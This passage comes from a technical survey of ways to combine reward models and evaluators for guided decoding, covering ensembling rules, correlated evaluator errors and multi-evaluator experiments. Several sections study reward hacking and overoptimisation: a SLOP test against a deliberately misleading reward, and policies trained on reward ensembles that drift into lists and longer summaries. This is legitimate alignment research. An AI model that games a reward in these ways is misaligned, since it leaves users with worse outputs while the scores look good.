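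A fourth rule, the product of experts, multiplies the members' probabilities. A reward model's score r enters the product as exp(r), so an equally weighted product of reward models ranks outputs in the same order as their mean score. The product can rank outputs differently from an average when the members output probabilities. If two models give one text probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 and another text 0.2 and 0.2, the average ranks the first text higher, but the product ranks the second higher because one very low probability makes the whole product low.

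*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the minimum, product and average belong to one family of generalised means. It reports that the product consistently beat averaging in text-generation tasks, although its ensembles combined language models rather than reward models.

### Combining scores before the output is complete

A rule that works for whole outputs can fail when applied one token at a time. Chan and colleagues tried to find physicists who are also authors by multiplying GPT-2's probabilities under the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They scored 200 completions twice, first multiplying the probabilities of whole completions and then multiplying those of each next token. The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.96 with scores from a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and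 author. The correlation was 0.09 for the token-by-token product, which gave too much weight to phrases such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

The difference comes from rescaling the products at each token so that they add up to 1. After "Carl", both prompts probably make "Sagan" very likely, so rescaling changes little. After "a", the probability spreads over many words, so their products are small and rescaling increases them a lot. The token-by-token rule therefore favours openings that suit both prompts, even when no particular ending does.

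The choice of rule also affects whether errors compound. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely. One consistent value function scores them 0.8 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.2 and 0.8, so both score the current prefix 0.5. Their average is 0.5 for the prefix and for both extensions, so it is consistent too. Their minimum is 0.5 for the prefix but 0.2 for both extensions, so the score falls whichever token comes next. The product also falls, with its square root going from 0.5 to 0.4. Averaging consistent value functions always preserves the consistency that makes intermediate errors cancel, while taking their minimum or product can lose it.

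### SLOP: a pool with calibrated weights

The rules so far treat every member alike. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, instead learn how much to trust each one. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool:

π(y | x) ∝ p₁(y | x)^ω₁ · p₂(y | x)^ω₂ · … · p_m(y | x)^ω_m

Each p is either a language model's probability or, for a reward model, exp(r). The target distribution is the special case where the base model has weight 1 and one reward model has weight 1/β. In an ordinary logarithmic pool, the weights are positive and add up to 1. SLOP also allows larger weights, which concentrate the distribution on fewer outputs, and negative weights, which make an output less likely the higher the model scores it.

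The calibration needs a small set of prompts with reliable rewards, such as questions with known answers:

1. The base model writes several candidates for each prompt. The program records every model's score and the true reward.
2. Starting from weights of 1, the program calculates how likely the pool is to select each candidate, and from this the expected true reward.
3. It adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise that reward. An optional penalty on the squared weights stops them from growing without limit.

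Wang and colleagues tested resistance to reward hacking (getting a high score without good quality) on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. They paired a 7-billion-parameter model with an artificial reward that favoured wrong answers at a chosen rate, and calibrated SLOP's weights on 200 questions. Always choosing the answer the reward favoured was only as accurate as the reward. SLOP relied more on the base model when the reward was less accurate. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, SLOP gave it a negative weight and used it to rule out answers. But each answer was a single letter, so the test can't show how a search over long text could exploit a real reward model's errors.

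A second experiment used four small language models to choose among solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Their scores were average log-probabilities per token. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over candidate pools of 20 to 200:

| Model that wrote the candidates | Single answer | Pool with equal weights | Best-of-N, best scoring rule | Calibrated pool, highest score |
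|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibrated weights clearly beat equal weights on candidates written by the three weaker models, but apparently not because errors cancelled. Calibration mostly shifted weight to the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini. For Qwen2's candidates, the weights were 35.0 for Phi-3.5-mini, 1.9 for Qwen3, −2.4 for Qwen2 and −9.4 for Gemma. Phi-3.5-mini's own answers were right more often than those any pool chose from the weaker models' candidates.

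Correlation between the models limits the accuracy of even the best-weighted average. In an idealised case from the paper, the score gap between the right and the wrong answer is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of 1 for each model. A single model is then right 84% of the time, and the average of four independent models is right 98% of the time. If the models' gaps have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of four is right 90% of the time, and adding more models can raise this only to about 92%.

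### From Coste to Eisenstein

Early results with reward model ensembles were promising. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model supplied the training labels and measured the final quality. To imitate disagreement between people, they flipped a quarter of the labels. With these noisy labels, best-of-N with an ensemble performed up to about 75% better than with a typical single model. Even with 12,500 candidates, quality did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum or the penalised mean, but it did fall with the plain mean. Adding a fifth member usually made little difference.

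Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues reported more mixed results. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 and fine-tuned each one five times on preference data, so they could vary the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds separately. Ensembles chose better summaries of Reddit posts than single models did. Summaries chosen by ensembles with different pretraining seeds beat the unoptimised model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for an average single model.

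The reward models in an ensemble still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the answers in a dialogue task were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. In another task, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. Ensembles didn't prevent these changes because every member scored the new outputs highly.

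The two papers' results may differ because of their labels. Unlike randomly flipped labels, human preferences contain patterns that all members could learn. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, for example, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and reinforcement learning greatly exaggerated this preference.

A newer comparison also gives little reason to prefer a complicated rule. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct solution for 10.0% of problems, and choosing by the minimum or the penalised mean gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. Using the best single evaluator gave one for 7.5%. These rates are low because the language model that wrote the solutions solved only 3% of problems.

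### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

The penalised mean lowers a score when the models disagree, but models that share an error don't disagree about it. Suppose four models each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, their scores have an expected variance of 0.75 around their mean, and the averaged error has a variance of 0.25. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.9, the expected variance of the scores falls to 0.075, a tenth as much, while the variance of the averaged error rises to 0.925.

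Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based on the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If every model scores an answer 8, the answer's true quality may be 8, or it may be 6 with every model scoring it 2 points too high. Only outside information, such as a human label or an exact check, can distinguish the two cases.

### How correlated are real evaluators?

Recent tests with outside labels show that evaluators' errors are strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. A majority vote was right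 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated voting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used more recent models. Each judge picked the better of two finished answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models:

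| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using different providers didn't make the errors independent. The most accurate models were also the most correlated, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports. Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation, but a majority vote of three strong models was still more accurate than a vote of all eleven. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the eleven models did better than the three (71.3% compared with 68.0%). A high effective number is therefore not a goal in itself, since it doesn't measure how large the members' errors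 are.

Part of the correlation among strong models could come from wrong labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors 3% of the time, each judge would appear to be 92% accurate and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels only on the open-weight judges. Flipping up to 10% of the labels raised those judges' correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. A small increase is expected for weak judges, because most of their apparent errors are real mistakes rather than the result of wrong labels.

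Both papers measured right and wrong votes by language models, and the correlations of continuous reward scores may differ. The closest figure for such scores is from Afrin and Shihab, who found that four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. However, they measured errors against another learned model's scores, so any noise in those scores also looks like an error the evaluators share.

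Reward models can share errors because they share training data or start from the same language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that models built on Llama and Gemma kept different preferences even after training on the same data, although more data reduced the gap. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tests the effect of adding words about race or gender in front of a text. Different base models had distinct biases, which became more alike after preference training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset may exaggerate its imbalances. An ensemble of reward models with different base models but the same preference data is therefore only partly diverse.

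*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour the outputs of their own base model, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that they may reward the style of models that are common in preference data. If several reward models in the ensemble come from the same family as the model that writes the candidates, they may all overrate that model's style.

### Are the errors more correlated on unfinished outputs?

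All of these ensemble and correlation results for evaluators concern finished outputs. No published work appears to measure how strongly reward models' errors correlate on prefixes. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) comes closest, showing that almost all the evaluators it tested were worse at finding errors in some kinds of reasoning step, such as breaking a problem into parts, than in others, such as deduction. This suggests shared weaknesses, but evaluators can be weak on the same kind of step without making mistakes on the same examples.

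The members' errors may be more correlated on prefixes than on finished answers. No member has access to the unwritten text, and members trained on similar data may rely on the same clues instead, such as a confident tone or a tidy sentence ending. If they were all trained on finished answers, they may all penalise a text that stops in the middle of a word. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles miss some errors because every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction far from its training data. Prefixes may also be far from that data.

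Process reward models can also share errors that come from their training labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes labeling each step by having Qwen models complete the solution from that step eight times. In one version, as in Math-Shepherd, a step got a positive label if at least one completion reached the correct answer. Reward models trained on these labels would tend to overrate the same steps, those that led to a correct answer by luck, and averaging the models wouldn't cancel that error.

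The correlation could also be lower. Training on finished answers doesn't fully determine how a model scores prefixes, so different models may score the same prefix differently. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that agreed on familiar text disagreed much more on unfamiliar text, especially if their pretraining differed. Averaging might remove much of the token-to-token fluctuation that Nikulkov observed, even if it leaves a shared bias against unfinished sentences.

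A direct test seems feasible for mathematics, where a program can check final answers. Comparing each score with the outcome of a single completion would exaggerate the correlation between members' errors, because the luck of that completion would count as an error for every member. For example, if luck has a variance of 3 and each member's own error has a variance of 1, even independent members would appear to have a correlation of 0.75. Afrin and Shihab describe a correction that uses two measurements of quality with independent errors, which two batches of rollouts from the same prefix would provide. One member's error would be measured against the first batch and another member's against the second. Averaging the product of these two errors over many prefixes would remove the luck and leave the covariance of the members' own errors.

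## Do evaluators with different jobs limit the errors better?

Averaging can't remove an error that every reward model in an ensemble shares. An evaluator that has different information or applies a different standard may catch it. A test suite, for example, gives the same result however convincing the comments in the code sound.

### A second reward model that filters the training data

Xie and colleagues use their second evaluator only in training. Their method, SP-PRM, starts with inherited labels, as PARGS does, but cuts each pair of answers at only a few random points. A larger reference reward model then scores both prefixes. If it prefers the losing answer's prefix, the pair drops out of the training data. If it agrees with the label, the pair gets a weight of 1/H, where

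H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and p = σ(gap between the reference model's two scores)

H is the entropy of the reference model's verdict, so the weight grows with the model's confidence. The weight is 1.4 for a gap near 0, 1.7 for a gap of 1, 5.2 for a gap of 3 and 25 for a gap of 5. A few confident verdicts can therefore outweigh many uncertain ones.

In principle, the two evaluators have different jobs. The inherited label records how the finished answers compared, while the reference model stands in for a person's opinion of the text so far. But the reference model was also trained on finished answers. Reward models of this kind agreed with the inherited labels on about 60% of 50-token prefixes, so the filter probably discards around 40% of the pairs at that length.

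For dialogue, Xie and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 291,000 prefix pairs, with a 7-billion-parameter reference model. GPT-4 then compared the guided answers of Llama 3 8B with its unguided ones. The table shows how often the guided answer won or tied:

| Decoding method | Original reward model | Trained on prefixes without the reference model | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
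| ARGS | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| Beam search, every token | 59.0% | 57.3% | 61.3% |
| Cascade reward sampling | 65.7% | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| Beam search, every 30 tokens | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

Xie and colleagues report gains of 3.6% to 10.3% in GPT-4's evaluations across their tasks. Individual comparisons vary more. With the 8B model and a 3B one, the changes on dialogue ranged from −2.0 to +6.3 points and averaged +2.9. On school mathematics they ranged from +2.0 to +10.5 points, but ARGS still did slightly worse than no guidance. The dialogue figures are multiples of a third of a percent, so there were probably 300 prompts, which would give a standard error of nearly 3 points. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single comparison.

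The ablation removes the reference model and trains the reward model on inherited labels alone. This made the reward model worse than leaving it unchanged in 11 of the 12 dialogue comparisons, and by an average of 3.6 points over all 12. In one example, a recipe for scrambled eggs degenerated into repeated words. Rashid and colleagues had found inherited labels helpful, so the harm may depend on the training setup.

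With best-of-N, SP-PRM lowered the average reward but raised the win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, in three of the four comparisons. With the 3B model and 64 candidates, for example, the reward fell from 3.26 to 3.04 while the win-or-tie rate rose from 71.7% to 77.7%. The paper's description suggests that the original reward model was also used to measure the average reward. If so, SP-PRM could not have raised it by choosing from the same candidates, because best-of-N with the original model already picks the one with the highest reward.

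These rows also raise a doubt about why SP-PRM works. Best-of-N never scores a prefix, yet it gained 3.2 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the methods that do. Some of the benefit may come from what the small reward model learned from the larger one. Guiding decoding with the 7B model directly would be a useful control. SP-PRM's practical advantage is that decoding needs only the small model, and the larger one scores each training pair once.

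### A cheap score followed by a reliable check

A program can also give most candidates a score that uses few resources and save a more demanding check for a small number. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) study how to find one correct solution with the fewest total resources. In their main experiments, writing and scoring a candidate uses 1 unit of resources and checking it uses 10.

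Suppose first that the program knows h, the probability that a candidate with a given score is correct. The best rule is to check every candidate whose h exceeds a threshold τ, which satisfies

10 · average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ

The expected total cost is then 10/τ. If 10% of candidates have a high score and half of those are correct, while 1% of the rest are correct, τ is 0.25 and the expected cost is 40. If every candidate were checked, the expected cost would be about 186.

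In practice, h is unknown and varies from problem to problem, so the proposed algorithm, ADAP, starts with a small search and expands it until a check succeeds. At these costs, the first round generates 8 candidates and checks up to 6 of them, in order of score. The second round adds 32 candidates and allows 12 checks, the third adds 64 and allows 24, and both numbers then double each round. Unchecked candidates stay in the pool, so a good one from an early round can still be checked later.

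Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best rule with full knowledge. The constant is large, but the bound holds for every solvable problem. The proof assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. A reward model that gives high scores to a certain kind of incorrect candidate can violate this assumption, and ADAP would then check those candidates first. The paper also shows that without some such assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a cost within a fixed multiple of the best.

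The experiments used competition mathematics problems, checked by exact comparison with the published answer, and programming problems, checked with a full set of hidden tests. The table compares ADAP with a policy that writes and checks fixed numbers of candidates using the same average compute. For each trial, the hindsight rows show the numbers of candidates written and checked that would have succeeded with the least compute. A program could choose these numbers only if it already knew the results of the checks.

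| Problems and policy | Candidates written | Checks | Mean cost | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, ADAP | 274 | 155 | 1,819 | 100% |
| Mathematics, fixed numbers | 266 | 155 | 1,816 | 74.4% |
| Mathematics, hindsight | 141 | 46 | 602 | 100% |
| Programming, ADAP | 140 | 61 | 748 | 100% |
| Programming, fixed numbers | 426 | 32 | 746 | 88.0% |
| Programming, hindsight | 92 | 9 | 180 | 100% |

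A fixed policy that also solved every trial used 2.9 times as much compute as ADAP on mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. ADAP reached 100% because it keeps going until it succeeds and the tests covered only problems with at least one correct solution among 512 samples. On mathematics, that left 27 of 60 problems. On the other 33, ADAP would have needed a compute limit.

Every policy in the table has the same two evaluators, so the table compares ways of using checks and doesn't directly test whether a second evaluator helps. The hindsight rows still give some evidence that one does. On mathematics, even the successful search with the fewest checks needed 46 on average, so many wrong solutions must have scored higher than the first correct one, at least on the harder problems. A program that returned the top-scoring solution without checking it would often have been wrong.

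The cheap score in these experiments ranked finished solutions, so no correct solution could disappear before the check had a chance to find it. The situation changes if the program also uses the score to prune unfinished outputs. However good the final check is,

probability of returning a correct output ≤ probability that a correct output survives pruning

Suppose a program has 20 partial solutions, two of which will end correctly, and keeps five. If the scores at that stage are no better than random, the program discards both good ones 55% of the time, and a perfect check of the finished solutions then rejects all five. Keeping 15 would lose both good ones 5% of the time, but the program would have to finish three times as many solutions. The selection failures that Yu and colleagues counted are losses of this kind.

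Restarting the search helps only if the pruning errors vary between runs. If each new search has a 10% chance of keeping a correct solution, ten searches find one 65% of the time, but if the scorer always rejects the approach that works, more searches don't help. Given exact final rewards, VGB avoids this limit because it can return to any prefix with a positive score.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

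Evaluators can also measure different qualities of the same text. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, apply this to image captions, which should mention the objects in a picture without inventing any. Their hallucination score comes from a reward model trained on preferences for captions without invented objects. Their coverage score comes from an object detector that lists what is in the picture and a program that counts how many of those objects the caption mentions. After every sentence, the decoding program compares 30 candidates by

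score = w · (hallucination score) + (1 − w) · (coverage score)

A high hallucination score means few inventions. Extra terms in the training loss push this score towards 1 for preferred captions and 0 for rejected ones, so the two scores have similar scales. The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two sets of pictures. "Invented" is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture, and "covered" is the share of the picture's objects that the caption mentions.

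| Weight w | COCO, invented | COCO, covered | AMBER, invented | AMBER, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.1% | 81.3% | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| 1 (hallucination score only) | 4.5% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 52.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 4.4% | 60.8% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| 0 (coverage score only) | 24.2% | 85.2% | 14.8% | 64.3% |

Each score alone pushes the captions too far in one direction. Guidance by coverage alone produced more inventions than no guidance, because that score does not penalise false objects. With w = 0.25, the captions covered as many COCO objects as the unguided ones and contained about half as many inventions. Combining the scores for each sentence also worked better than taking half the captions from each single-score run, which would give about 14% inventions and 81% coverage on COCO, both worse than with w = 0.25.

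The coverage score was useful even though its object detector was unreliable. On COCO, 37% of its detections were wrong and it missed 44% of the objects. The hallucination score presumably offsets some of these errors, because it comes from a different model and different data.

Scoring unfinished captions worked better here than scoring unfinished outputs did in the earlier mathematics experiments. With the hallucination score alone, choosing among five candidates per sentence produced fewer invented objects than choosing among 30 whole captions. An invented object is visible as soon as its sentence ends, and scoring at sentence ends avoids half-written words. Captioning took 14.8 seconds with 30 candidates per sentence, 6.8 seconds with 10, and 1.4 seconds without guidance. These times don't include running the second evaluator.

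Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, trained separate process reward models for qualities such as accuracy and engagement. Each decoding run used only one of them, to choose among five candidates per step. The results show what happens to the quality that nobody measures during decoding:

| Guidance | Mathematics, accurate | Mathematics, engaging | Tutoring, accurate | Tutoring, engaging |
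|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 51.3% | 64.0% | 33.8% |
| Accuracy model | 76.3% | 47.2% | 71.3% | 26.6% |
| Engagement model | 70.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 46.6% |

The accuracy model lowered engagement in tutoring by about 7 points. The smaller drop in mathematics could be noise, since the unguided engagement score varied by more than 5 points between runs. Learned models scored both accuracy and engagement in tutoring, so those scores are less trustworthy than the ones for mathematical accuracy.

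Shen and colleagues achieved high accuracy and high engagement together by dividing the work between training and decoding. They first trained the language model for both, with a separate output layer for each, and then averaged the layers' outputs. This gave 72.5% accuracy and 87.3% engagement in mathematics. Guiding that model with a forward-looking accuracy score raised accuracy to 80.0% and lowered engagement only to 85.5%. Guiding the untrained model with the same score gave 79.9% accuracy but only 45.5% engagement. However, the language model that judged engagement also appears to have labelled the training data, which probably inflates the engagement figures. Guidance also slowed decoding, which took 39.1 seconds with a process reward model and 9.7 seconds with random sampling.

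### When a weighted sum hides a failure

A weighted sum allows a high score on one quality to make up for a low score on another. Suppose the captioning program has three candidates, with invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Candidate | Hallucination score | Coverage score | Sum at w = 0.5 | At least 0.6 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.680 | Yes |
| Full of objects, some invented | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.725 | No |
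| Accurate but sparse | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | No |

The caption with invented objects has the highest sum, because its perfect coverage outweighs its poor hallucination score. No weight w selects the balanced caption, because it beats the second caption only if w is above 0.58 and the third only if w is below 0.51. A threshold of 0.6 on each score does select it.

Shen and colleagues report a similar problem in training. They added scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness with equal weights and optimised the sum with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Helpfulness rose from 0.58 to 0.68, but honesty fell from 0.30 to 0.29 and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.15. The total of the three averages still rose from 1.07 to 1.11, so the total alone would not have revealed the two declines. Summing the scores doesn't fully explain these declines, because PPO also failed to find the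 best total. Shen and colleagues' own method reached a total of 1.26 and improved all three qualities.

Averages can make such conflicts look rarer than they are. Helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.72 in the evaluation data but disagreed in 24% of the samples.

Thresholds also cause problems, especially for unfinished outputs. A program can reject a caption after the first sentence if it mentions an object that isn't in the picture, because later sentences can't correct that error. But an object the caption has not yet mentioned may still appear later. If a picture contains ten objects and the first sentence mentions three, a coverage threshold of 0.6 would reject even the opening of a perfect caption. A program should therefore apply the coverage threshold only at the end, or raise it gradually as the caption grows.

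A threshold also needs a score with a meaningful scale, which ordinary preference training doesn't provide. Each added threshold can also reject good outputs by mistake. If each one passes 90% of good outputs and the mistakes are independent, two thresholds together pass 81% and ten pass 35%. When no candidate passes, the program needs a fallback, such as sampling again or taking the candidate with the smallest shortfall. Neither Mañas and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues compared thresholds with sums, so the choice between them in guided decoding remains largely untested.

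### Panels that check different aspects

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) used several language models as verifiers to check different aspects of candidate answers. They wrote 20 prompts for Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, each specifying an aspect, such as mathematical correctness or factual accuracy, and a method, such as checking step by step. Each verifier votes true or false, and the answer with the most true votes wins. For each subject, they selected the group of verifiers that worked best on separate validation questions.

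They tested the panel only on finished answers. The table averages the results for eight language models, each of which wrote 16 answers per question:

| Questions | Most common answer | Highest reward model score | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.0% | 59.6% | 62.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 58.6% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.0% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
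| HumanEval (programming) | 68.0% | 73.4% | 73.3% |

The panel beat the reward model by a few points on the first two sets and matched it on the others. The panel also used much more computation, since every verifier examined all 16 answers and some reasoned at length before voting. The 8-billion-parameter reward model gave each answer one score. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using several verifiers from that of using language models that can reason.

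A more informative control ran the single best verifier as many times as there were verifiers in the panel. Averaged over four language models, single answers without any selection scored 65.7% on MMLU-Pro, the repeated verifier 69.3%, and the diverse panel 70.4%. On GPQA, the figures were 44.8%, 48.5% and 50.0%. Repeating one good verifier achieved about three quarters of the panel's gain. The remaining point or so is within the noise of tests with 300 and 100 questions, and with Gemini 1.5 Pro on GPQA, the repeated verifier scored 6 points higher than the panel.

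The effect may be small partly because all 20 verifiers used only two language models. A different prompt changes what a model checks, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. Lifshitz and colleagues didn't measure how strongly the verifiers' errors were correlated.

Counting votes, like a weighted sum, can also hide a failure. In one of the paper's illustrations, a verifier for unit conversions approves a wrong solution because the problem contains no units. The verifier makes no error, but its vote counts as much as the vote of one that checked the algebra. If only one of five specialists can detect a fatal mistake, the faulty answer may get four votes and beat a correct answer that two specialists wrongly rejected. Giving every specialist a veto would prevent this, but if each wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, independently of the others, only 59% of correct answers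 would survive.

### One evaluator or two for the same money?

A second evaluator uses computation that could have generated more candidates. A simple model shows when the evaluator is the better use of that computation. Suppose an output has two independent qualities, accuracy and completeness, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its overall quality is their sum. A specialist measures one of them with an error variance of 1. A generalist measures the overall quality with an error variance of 2, the same as the total for two specialists. All errors are normally distributed.

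The program has a budget of 24 units. Writing a candidate uses 1 unit and each score uses 0.5, so the program can write and score 16 candidates with one evaluator or 12 with two. It keeps the candidate with the highest total score. The last two columns show the expected gain in overall quality over a random candidate. In the final column, the qualities conflict, with a correlation of −0.5.

| Evaluators | Candidates | Gain, independent qualities | Gain, conflicting qualities |
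|---|---|---|---|
| One accuracy specialist | 16 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy and completeness specialists | 12 | 1.63 | 0.94 |
| One generalist | 16 | 1.77 | 1.02 |
| Two generalists, errors correlated at 0.5 | 12 | 1.74 | 1.03 |

The second specialist is worth adding because the first gives no information about completeness. When the qualities conflict, using only the accuracy specialist raises accuracy by 1.25 and lowers completeness by 0.62. A second generalist adds almost nothing, since it does the same job as the first and shares half of its error variance. But a single generalist does better than two specialists here, which a comparison with only one specialist would not show. When the qualities are independent, the generalist keeps that advantage until its error variance reaches 2.7.

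A fair experiment therefore needs several controls:

- Equal total computation, including the evaluators' own reasoning, and not just equal numbers of candidates.
- A single evaluator with the same resources, such as a larger model or the best verifier asked repeatedly.
- A measure of quality that played no part in selecting the outputs.
- For partial outputs, a run in which the same evaluators score only the finished outputs.

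The studies above meet these conditions only in part:

| Study | Equal computation | Single evaluator with the same resources | Separate measure of quality | Scores partial outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | In decoding, not in training | No | Yes, GPT-4 on dialogue | Yes, and finished ones for comparison |
| Dughmi and colleagues | Yes, but only between ways of spending it | No | No, the exact check does both jobs | No |
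| Mañas and colleagues | Equal numbers of candidates | No | Yes, benchmark annotations | Yes, and finished ones with one score |
| Shen and colleagues | No decoding run with two evaluators | No | Yes for mathematical accuracy | Yes |
| Lifshitz and colleagues | Equal numbers of queries, on MATH | Yes, one verifier asked repeatedly | Yes, known answers and tests | No |

Lifshitz and colleagues come closest to an equal-compute test. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write up to 256 answers per MATH problem and plotted accuracy against the total number of queries to the writer and the verifiers. With few queries, the panel did worse than the reward model, because the verifiers' queries left fewer for writing answers. With many queries it did better, reaching 69% while the reward model levelled off at about 61%. But a query to a verifier that reasons step by step can take far more computing time than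 one reward model score, so the panel would need more computing time to overtake the reward model than the query counts suggest.

Of the five studies, only that of Mañas and colleagues combines two evaluators' scores while the output is still incomplete. The number of candidates was the same with one evaluator or two, so the second evaluator added computation. It probably added little, since the evaluators were much smaller than most of the captioning models, but a panel of language models that reasoned about every sentence would need much more.
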